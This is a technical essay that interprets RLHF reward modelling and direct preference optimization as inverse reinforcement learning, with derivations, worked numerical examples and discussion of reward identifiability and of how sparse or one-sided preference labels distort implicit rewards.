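# Reading RLHF and direct preference optimization as inverse reinforcement learning

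## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt, a first round of training turns their comparisons into a numerical reward, and a second round adjusts the model so that its responses receive a higher reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an older subject with roots in control theory and economics. It starts with behaviour, such as the routes taxi drivers take, and infers the reward that best explains it.

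Since 2023 a line of theory has held that preference training is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and that the trained language model itself encodes the inferred reward. The idea took its present shape with direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. By 2026 it also covered on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own samples, using a teacher's token probabilities as the score. The idea's usefulness depends on how much of a reward can be recovered from behaviour, which is less than the field's name suggests.

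### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A language model is a policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, so we can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. We can also treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. Both descriptions are correct because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most of what follows uses the single-action version because it keeps the algebra short. The token-level version, with its soft Q-functions, came in 2024.

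The forward problem is to find the policy that collects the most of a known reward. The inverse problem is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the earliest treatments of the problem in machine learning.

Behavioural cloning copies behaviour directly and needs only supervised learning. The usual reason to infer the reward instead is transfer, which means using what was learned in one environment to predict behaviour in another. If a bridge closes, a record of the turns a driver took doesn't help predict the new route, but it helps to know that the driver minds hard left turns more than an extra mile. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) states that predicting what agents will do in a changed environment may require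 the specific reward they face, rather than any reward that fits their observed behaviour.

### Why the inverse problem is ambiguous

Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If the reward is the same constant everywhere, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Excluding constant rewards still leaves many candidates. Cao and colleagues point out that if an agent always takes the same action in a given state, any reward that is positive for that action and zero for the rest will explain the choice.

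Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, and it persists even in the limit of infinite data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that remain equally plausible the "feasible set". They observe that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one.

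Maximum-entropy IRL removes the worst of the trouble by changing the assumption about the agent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the idea that people always take the best path. They supposed instead that a person takes a path ζ with probability

P(ζ) = exp(reward(ζ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. (This is the version for settings where actions have certain outcomes.) Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72. The formula follows from a principle. Consider every distribution over paths whose average features (miles of interstate, number of hard left turns) match those of the observed drivers, and choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one least committed to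 any particular path beyond what the matching requires.

A constant reward now implies that drivers take all routes equally often, which a day's data would refute. An observer can also use the frequencies to infer how much better one route is than another. A driver who never errs reveals only which of two routes is better, but if another driver takes the better one three times in four, the gap in reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The apparent mistakes therefore let an observer measure the reward, and the measurement is only as accurate as the assumption about how people make them.

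Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model by maximum likelihood. They took the reward to be a weighted sum of features, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature count minus the count that the current weights predict. If drivers use more interstate than the model predicts, the weight on interstate goes up. They tried this on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, with a road network of over 300,000 segments and 22 features. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely path under the model shared 78.79% of its distance with the route driven, against 72.38% for a model that picks the fastest route and 77.74% for the best competing IRL method. The gain over the competing IRL method is real but small, and it only measures route prediction on the same road network, which leaves open whether the inferred reward is the drivers' own.

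The maximum-entropy model applies the exponential to whole paths. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch. The model gives each road a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential at each junction, scoring each turn by the best route that remains after it, gives the lone road 50% and the other two 25% each. Anyone converting between rewards for whole responses and rewards for single tokens has to avoid this mistake.

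### What remains unidentified

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much ambiguity survives. Their agent acts over many steps and maximises discounted reward plus β times the entropy of its policy, where β is a positive weight (they write λ). Suppose an observer knows everything except the reward: the policy, the way actions lead from state to state, the discount factor γ, and β. Pick any function v of the state at all. There is then exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function, the value of a state being the regularized reward the agent can expect from there on:

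r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states the action may lead to. The policy fixes the first term, but nothing in the data fixes v. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state.

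The free part of the reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that adding this term to the reward of each step does not change which policies are optimal. Along any path, the potentials cancel except for a remainder that depends only on where the path began. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, can make the resulting policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

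For example, suppose a four-token response earns a reward of 2 on its last token and 0 on the others. With no discounting, potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on the first four states and 0 at the end turn the rewards (0, 0, 0, 2) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The total reward and the best policy stay the same. We therefore can't determine which reward sequence was the true one from judgements of whole responses or from watching someone write, however much we watch.

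In the classical problem, doubling every reward does not change the best policy. If the agent has an entropy bonus, doubling the rewards makes its policy less random, because its behaviour depends on the ratio of reward to β. An observer can therefore recover the scale of the rewards if they know β, but otherwise only the ratio.

Extra observations or assumptions can narrow the set of possible rewards further. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, fixes the reward up to a constant. It is hard to see what a second environment would be for text, where every action only appends a token. Economists instead use an "anchor action", which Kang (2026) describes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. They assume that the reward of one action in each state is known, usually zero, and derive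 the other rewards from it. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeller supplies. The anchor removes the ambiguity by convention, since it is not chosen from the data.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward that explains a policy is β log π(a|s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Fitting a class of policies by maximum likelihood is equivalent to entropy-regularized IRL over rewards of the form β log p, where p ranges over that class and its log-probabilities are bounded. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the likelihood of example responses, therefore also counts as IRL. This makes reading a reward off a trained model unremarkable in itself, but it becomes interesting if the reward gives sensible scores to responses that weren't used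 in training.

### Stage one of RLHF: fitting a reward

RLHF usually begins with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and mark the one they prefer. To turn the marks into a reward one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

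where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model, typically a language model with an output layer that returns a single number, to maximise the sum of log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over all the comparisons, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser.

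This is the stage that resembles inverse reinforcement learning. The Bradley–Terry formula is Ziebart's formula with the alternatives limited to the two responses shown to the annotator, instead of every possible path. The gradients also have the same form. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient for one comparison is the chosen response's features minus the average features of the two responses, weighted by the model's probability of each being chosen. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats RLHF and maximum-entropy IRL within a single framework on similar grounds. Economists use a version of the model that suggests what the randomness in the choices might be. Kang shows that maximum-entropy IRL makes the same predictions as a model in which the chooser always takes the best option,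 but judges each by its reward plus a random shock from a Gumbel distribution. With two options and one decision, this model is Bradley–Terry.

Usage varies. Lazzati and Metelli reserve "IRL" for learning from demonstrations and "RLHF" for learning from comparisons, and use "reward learning" for both. The distinction is somewhat useful because a taxi driver acts on the reward that the observer wants to find, while an annotator judges text that someone or something else wrote. The reward inferred in stage one is therefore the annotators', not the language model's.

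A milder form of the earlier ambiguity remains. Adding any amount c(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so every predicted choice stays the same. This is the free function v again, in the single-step case. Comparisons can therefore determine the reward at best up to an unknown constant for each prompt. Even that depends on noise in the annotator's choices. If an annotator always chooses the response with the higher reward, we learn only how the responses rank, because the size of a reward gap is estimated from how often each response is chosen. The Bradley–Terry model also makes strong assumptions: everyone shares a single reward, preferences are never cyclic, and the error rate depends only on the reward gap, regardless of how long or difficult the responses are.

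Zhu and colleagues prove that, where the assumption does hold and the true reward is linear, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true reward. A policy trained on the estimate can still fail, because a reward that is accurate on average can be wrong for the high-scoring responses that an optimiser selects. A pessimistic variant, which lowers rewards where the comparisons leave them uncertain, yields better policies under certain assumptions about coverage, meaning how far the compared responses span the ones a policy might produce.

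### Stage two: maximising it under a penalty

The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward is now given, and the task is the forward one of finding a policy that does well by it. The one unusual ingredient is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. For each prompt the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If the reference gave every response the same probability, the penalty would reduce to the entropy bonus of the previous pages, up to a constant.

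This problem has an exact solution, which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so attach a multiplier μ to that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y|x), and set the result to zero:

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β − μ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y)/β − (β + μ)/β

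The last term is the same for every response. Exponentiating therefore gives π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) times a constant, and the constraint fixes the constant:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Collecting terms also shows that J(π) equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*, so J(π) is lower than the maximum by β times that divergence.

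The solution is again an exponential in the reward, now weighted by the reference model's probability for each response. It holds for any β above zero, provided that the reward is bounded above and the policy gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model, whatever its reward. The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which is not true in a real training run. Fan notes that practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, optimise surrogates for this objective and need not reach π*.

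For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The products add up to Z, about 2.793, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. Response C goes from least likely to most likely, but A, with the lowest reward, keeps nearly a fifth of the probability because it had a high probability under the reference model. Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 and the KL divergence is 0.32, so the objective is about 1.03, which equals log Z, as it should. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 but a divergence of log 5, about 1.61. The objective would then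 be 0.39, lower than the 0.70 from keeping the reference model unchanged.

The optimum depends strongly on the weight β. At β = 0.5 the optimal probabilities are 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, and at β = 5 they are 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256, which is still close to the reference. Doubling both β and the rewards leaves the optimum unchanged.

Each step of the derivation can be reversed to go from policy to reward, and DPO uses this. The example shows the limit on how much of the reward can be recovered from the policy. If the rewards 0, 1 and 2 are replaced by 10, 11 and 12, every product and Z grow by a factor of exp(10), so the last column stays the same. The chances that an annotator prefers C to B, or B to A, also stay the same.

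## 2023: direct preference optimization fits a reward by fitting a policy

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has a short formula, but it is hard to use directly because its normalising term, Z(x), is a sum over every response the model could write, which is too many to enumerate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward in terms of the policy, then fitting the policy to the annotators' comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of comparisons and does not sample from the model during training.

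### Deriving the loss

Start with the optimal policy for a reward r:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Take the logarithm of both sides:

log π_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Then multiply by β and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

This holds for any reward and its own optimal policy, so it also holds for the annotators' true reward r* and the policy π* that is optimal for it. We know neither of them, and we still can't compute the last term. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels:

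r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ is σ of this difference, and the only unknown in it is the policy. Replacing π* with a trainable language model π_θ and maximising the likelihood of the annotators' choices gives the DPO loss:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

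Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other one, and E is the average over the comparisons. The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model with the same loss, except that the reward is now the implicit reward

r̂(x,y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

This removes the need for a second stage. If we put r̂ into the formula for the optimal policy, the reference probabilities cancel, Z(x) equals one, and the result is π_θ. Whatever its parameters, the model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so training only has to make that reward fit the comparisons.

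For a single comparison, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

β σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) × [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the factor in front weights each comparison. Training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every weight is β/2. The weight falls towards zero as the model comes to rank the pair correctly by a wide margin, and rises towards β if the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

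The weights also explain why training can stop at a finite reward gap. Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, so annotators choose the better one 73.1% of the time. When the implicit rewards also differ by 1 (with β at 1), each vote for the better response has a weight of σ(−1), or 0.269, and each vote for the worse one has a weight of 0.731. Votes for the better response are more frequent but have proportionally less weight, so the two effects on the gap cancel exactly. If annotators never chose the worse response, the gap would keep growing.

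### Which reward the policy encodes

In the three-response example from the previous section, we can recover each response's implicit reward at β = 1 by dividing its optimal probability by its reference probability and taking the logarithm. For C, this is log(0.529/0.2), or 0.973. The last column repeats the calculation at β = 0.5, where the optimal policy is much more concentrated on C.

| Response | True reward | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 0.5 |
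|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.027 | −1.306 |
| B | 1 | −0.027 | −0.306 |
| C | 2 | 0.973 | 0.694 |

The gaps between responses are correct in both columns. Only the constant differs. It equals β log Z(x), which is 1.027 at β = 1, and is also the highest value the KL-penalised objective can reach for the prompt. An implicit reward is therefore the response's true reward minus the value of the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action minus the value of the state is called an advantage.

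Rafailov and colleagues state the general result using equivalence classes. Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x) for some function f. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, as in the previous section's example of adding 10 to every reward. The ambiguity in the comparisons therefore does not matter for training a policy.

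The paper's representation theorem shows that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. The proof starts with any reward r in the class and subtracts β log Z(x). This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is in the same class, and by the derivation above it equals β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Each class contains only one such reward, because adding f(x) to a reward multiplies Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), and the log-ratio form requires Z(x) to equal one.

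A reward written as a log-ratio can represent any pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but a network with limited capacity may not be able to represent it. The implicit rewards can rank responses to the same prompt, but they can't be used to tell which of two prompts received the better answer. Even if every response to one prompt is ten points better than the corresponding response to another, the implicit rewards for the two prompts can be identical.

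The choice of constant does matter in ordinary reinforcement learning. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward doesn't change the optimum, but without it the gradient estimates that PPO relies on can be very noisy. Practitioners usually reduce the noise by learning a separate value function or subtracting the reward of a human-written response. The log-ratio form of the reward already has β log Z(x) subtracted.

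### What this bought in practice

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. GPT-2-large, a small language model, continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive of two continuations as preferred. Across 22 runs covering all the methods they compared, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. Both methods maximise the same objective, so PPO's lower reward in that case must come from poorer optimisation, and DPO replaces that part of RLHF.

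The DPO paper also describes a model trained on people's comparisons to summarise Reddit posts. With the language model GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO beat human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

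These are good results for a much simpler procedure, though the largest model had only six billion parameters. They all concern the policy, and none of the experiments checked how well the implicit reward scores responses from other sources, which one would want to know before using it as a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as eliminating the need for explicit reward modelling. DPO still fits a reward implicitly, and it makes the same assumptions about annotators as RLHF does.

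### Comparisons and demonstrations

Whether this counts as inverse reinforcement learning depends on what IRL requires. The natural benchmark is maximum-entropy IRL.

| | Maximum-entropy IRL | RLHF reward modelling | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is observed | Paths that a person took | Which of two responses an annotator preferred | Which of two responses an annotator preferred |
| Assumed model of choice | Exponential in reward, over all possible paths | Exponential in reward, over the two responses (Bradley–Terry) | The same, with the reward written as a log-ratio |
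| What is inferred | The reward of the person acting | The annotators' reward, up to a constant for each prompt | The same, with the constant set so that Z(x) = 1 |
| What is returned | A reward, from which one can compute a policy | A reward model, which a second stage then maximises | A policy, which gives the reward when compared with the reference |

RLHF reward modelling and DPO use the same data and the same model of how people choose between responses. They differ only in whether a separate model or the policy itself represents the reward. Either both are IRL or neither is, depending on whether comparisons can take the place of demonstrations.

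Zhu and colleagues formally link Bradley–Terry to maximum-entropy IRL through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. In this model, a person ranking several options picks each one first with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks from the remaining options in the same way until all are ranked. Bradley–Terry is the case with two options, and maximum-entropy IRL is the case in which the options are all the possible paths and the person makes only the first pick.

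The shared framework allowed Zhu and colleagues to prove the first bound on how much data maximum-entropy IRL needs. With comparisons, the bound on the error in the estimated reward is proportional to the square root of d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. The bound for demonstrations also shrinks with the square root of n, but it grows with the number of possible paths, and text has so many that the bound is useless there. It is only an upper bound, however, and they suggest that it could be improved by splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons. A demonstration can be seen as many comparisons because the person chose it over everything else they could have done, whereas an annotator's label records a choice over one alternative.

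The same log-ratio reward can be fitted to comparisons or to demonstrations. Fitting it to comparisons is DPO. If we assume that demonstrations come from the optimal policy under the KL penalty, fitting the reward to them is supervised fine-tuning, much as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result.

The policy plays a different role in DPO, though. In classical IRL, the policy is the evidence, since it is what the taxi drivers actually do. In DPO, the evidence is the annotators' choices. Nobody has observed π*, the policy that would maximise the annotators' reward under a KL penalty, and the derivation uses it mainly to write down the reward. The randomness in the annotators' choices sets the scale of the reward, and the person running the training picks β. This is why the reward gaps in the example stayed the same at both values of β even though the policy changed.

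Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, arrived at the DPO loss from the IRL side at about the same time. Their starting point was the Q-function, the expected future reward from taking an action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. For a fixed policy, the reward can be written in terms of it:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state under the same policy. Knowing an agent's policy leaves one free number per state, as Cao and colleagues showed. A Q-function contains one number for every state and action, which is enough to determine the reward completely when γ is below one. Hejna and Sadigh put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward and trained the Q-function on comparisons, while improving the policy as they went. If the problem has only one step, there is no next state and Q is just the reward.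 With a KL penalty, Q is then β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The second term cancels and the loss is DPO's.

Hejna and Sadigh's experiments on simulated robots also show how much trouble the unidentified constant can cause. Comparisons do not fix the overall level of the reward, so in a problem with many steps the Q-values can keep rising without improving the fit. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalizing large rewards. Without the penalty, the score on one task with a hopping robot fell from 73.6 to 10.4. DPO needs no such penalty for the constant, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one. Their method matched or beat their own version of the usual two-stage approach on six of eight tasks with real human preferences.

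### Whether people compare rewards or regret

All of these derivations assume that people compare the total reward of two options. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this is often wrong when people judge short segments of behaviour. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and people compare two segments of two steps each, one moving directly towards the goal and the other moving away from it. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will be indifferent, but most people would surely prefer the first.

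They propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how much worse a segment is than acting optimally. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

V*(start) − ( sum of rewards + V*(end) )

where V* is the value of a state under the optimal policy. Equivalently, it is minus the sum of the optimal advantages A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) of the actions taken. In the example, the segment towards the goal has a regret of 0 and the other has a regret of 4, so a logistic model based on regret predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-world game and found that the regret model predicted them better. They also proved that unlimited regret-based preferences identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Preferences based on total reward do not guarantee this in several cases, including when each segment is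 a single step.

Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide if both segments start in the same state, have deterministic transitions and end in a terminal state. If the task ends with the response, two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so the models agree. In a longer conversation, the task continues after the response. An annotator may then prefer a clarifying question because of the answer it will make possible later, which means judging value as well as the reward so far.

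*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but we fit a reward as usual, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage. The exact advantage is safe to use as a reward because it is the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential, and so has the same optimal policies. It also makes planning unnecessary, since the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate score. Knox and colleagues argue that this better explains chat models, whose developers fit a reward to conversations with many turns but then optimise each response as if nothing followed it. That procedure ignores the future if the fitted function is a reward, but it is correct if the function is an advantage. An estimated advantage is less safe than an exact one because, if its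 highest value in some states is not zero, an agent may score better by looping than by finishing the task.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret model into a training method. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the optimal policy satisfies

A*(s,a) = β log π*(a|s)

If people compare sums of advantages, we can therefore replace each advantage with a log-probability and train the policy directly. The loss for a pair of segments is

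−log σ( β Σ γᵗ log π_θ(a⁺|s⁺) − β Σ γᵗ log π_θ(a⁻|s⁻) )

where the sums run over the steps t of the preferred segment (+) and the rejected one (−). Nothing has to cancel in this derivation, because an advantage already has the value of the state subtracted. The two segments can therefore start in different states, which DPO does not allow. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case with segments of one action and a shared starting state. This fits the example above, where the implicit reward was the true reward minus the value of the prompt.

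Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one label per segment, it outperformed earlier methods on five of the six. The version that learned from images used about a fifth as many parameters as a two-stage baseline and trained 1.6 times as fast. But the labels were based on regret calculated from a fully trained agent, so they followed the same model of choice that the method assumes. Results with real human preferences were mixed. The method scored 109 against the two-stage baseline's 89 on one hopping task, but 48 against 72 on one walking task. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules that didn't match the regret model. If they are right, the method's performance depends heavily on how well its model of choice fits the people giving the labels.

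### A judge is not a demonstrator

A more basic objection to calling any of this IRL is that an annotator who picks one of two supplied texts has not pursued a goal, as a taxi driver does, or demonstrated how to achieve one. Hejna and Sadigh write that IRL and learning from preferences both aim to model an expert's reward, but that comparisons differ so much from optimal demonstrations that they call for a very different approach.

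IRL needs only a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each observed choice under each candidate reward. The framework of Zhu and colleagues supplies such a rule for both drivers and annotators, and the estimation does not depend on whether the person acted or judged. Demonstrations are not obviously better evidence than judgments, because they are informative only if people can act close to optimally, and many people can recognise a good summary that they could not have written. The regret model assumes that people can tell good behaviour from bad, which Knox and colleagues compare to the assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate good behaviour.

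The reply is right about method, but it makes IRL a very broad category that would include any logistic regression of choices on features. It also means that the inferred reward belongs to whatever process produced the labels, which in the film-review experiment was a classifier with no goals.

The likelihood also uses a single reward for all annotators, but human annotators may not share one. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from DPO and PPO, two raters agreed only 65% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters who share one reward but judge noisily would agree this often if the reward gap in every pair were about 1.2. A population in which 77% of raters always prefer one summary and 23% always prefer the other would produce the same rate of agreement. DPO fits the same policy in both cases, even though the second population contains two groups who want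 different things.

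## 2023 to 2026: how few, one-sided or narrow comparisons distort the inferred reward

DPO recovers the annotators' reward, up to a constant for each prompt, if the data include how often people prefer each response to the others. But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, and the pairs cover a tiny part of what a language model could write. This leaves the reward partly undetermined, and in DPO any error in the reward is also an error in the policy.

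### One label per pair

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B and choose A every time. As the previous section noted, the fitted reward gap then grows without limit. The optimal policy under the KL penalty satisfies

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B))/β )

An infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite, so B gets a probability of zero however heavy the penalty. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (first released as a preprint in October 2023). They also noted that the penalty gets weaker as preferences get closer to unanimous.

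This can happen even when annotators disagree. If 80% of them would choose A, three independent votes all go to A 51% of the time. A single vote is always one-sided, and 20% of the time it goes to B.

The reward model in RLHF has the same infinite optimum but doesn't reach it in practice. Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularise reward models, which then underfit one-sided labels, and this keeps the rewards finite. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy shifts towards A. With a fitted reward gap of 3, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 20 at β = 1, but only by 1.8 at β = 5. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection, although stopping training early provides some of it.

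Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, studied a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. They proved that a policy minimises the DPO loss in the limit if the rejected responses' total probability goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. Such a policy can therefore give nearly all its probability to responses that appear in no pair.

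The three-response example from the earlier sections shows how this can happen. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the only label ranks A above B, and β is 1. A sensible policy might assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a DPO loss of 0.21. A second policy assigns A a probability of one in a million, B one in a trillion, and C the rest. Its loss is less than 0.000002 because A is still a million times as likely as B. The second policy therefore has a much lower loss, even though it almost never produces the response the annotator chose.

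Raising β doesn't help, because it only slows the approach to such a policy. Fisch and colleagues argue that their simplified setting is closer to practice than it looks, because real datasets have one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of parameters. I think they are right about what the loss permits. But a real network shares parameters across responses, so lowering B's probability also changes the probabilities of similar responses. The theorem does not determine which of the many minimisers training will approach.

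### Bounding the reward

One remedy is to change what the policy maximises. Azar and colleagues consider a family of objectives in which the reward is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)), where p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that annotators prefer y to a response y′ from the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Bradley–Terry holds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the usual RLHF objective. This Ψ has no upper limit, and it increases about as much when q rises from 99% to 99.6% as when q rises from 50% to 73%.

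Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. The reward is then a win rate, which can't exceed one. To fit it, write h for the difference in log-ratios that DPO also uses:

h = log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) )

IPO fits this difference by least squares to 1/β when the first response in a pair wins and to 0 when it loses. Each comparison counts once in each order. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

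( h − 1/(2β) )²

so even unanimous votes for A have a finite target. At β = 1 they multiply the odds of A against B by 1.65, and at β = 0.1 by 148. If the votes split 80 to 20, the best h falls to 0.3/β. The weight β keeps its effect in every case.

IPO is less attractive as a way to infer a reward because a win rate depends on the competition. Adding weak responses to the dataset can change the gap between two good ones, so the policy reflects the pool of responses as well as the response itself. Better theory also doesn't guarantee better results. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of conversational answers, IPO had a length-corrected win rate of 20.4%, and DPO had 25.1%.

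Fisch and colleagues bring back the explicit reward model, which they train on the comparisons and use to score a set of responses in advance. They then fit the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match the differences in score. The loss is the squared error between these differences, so its targets are finite whenever the scores are. The method needs no reinforcement learning and no human labels for the scored responses. They prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the RLHF objective if the responses are sufficiently diverse.

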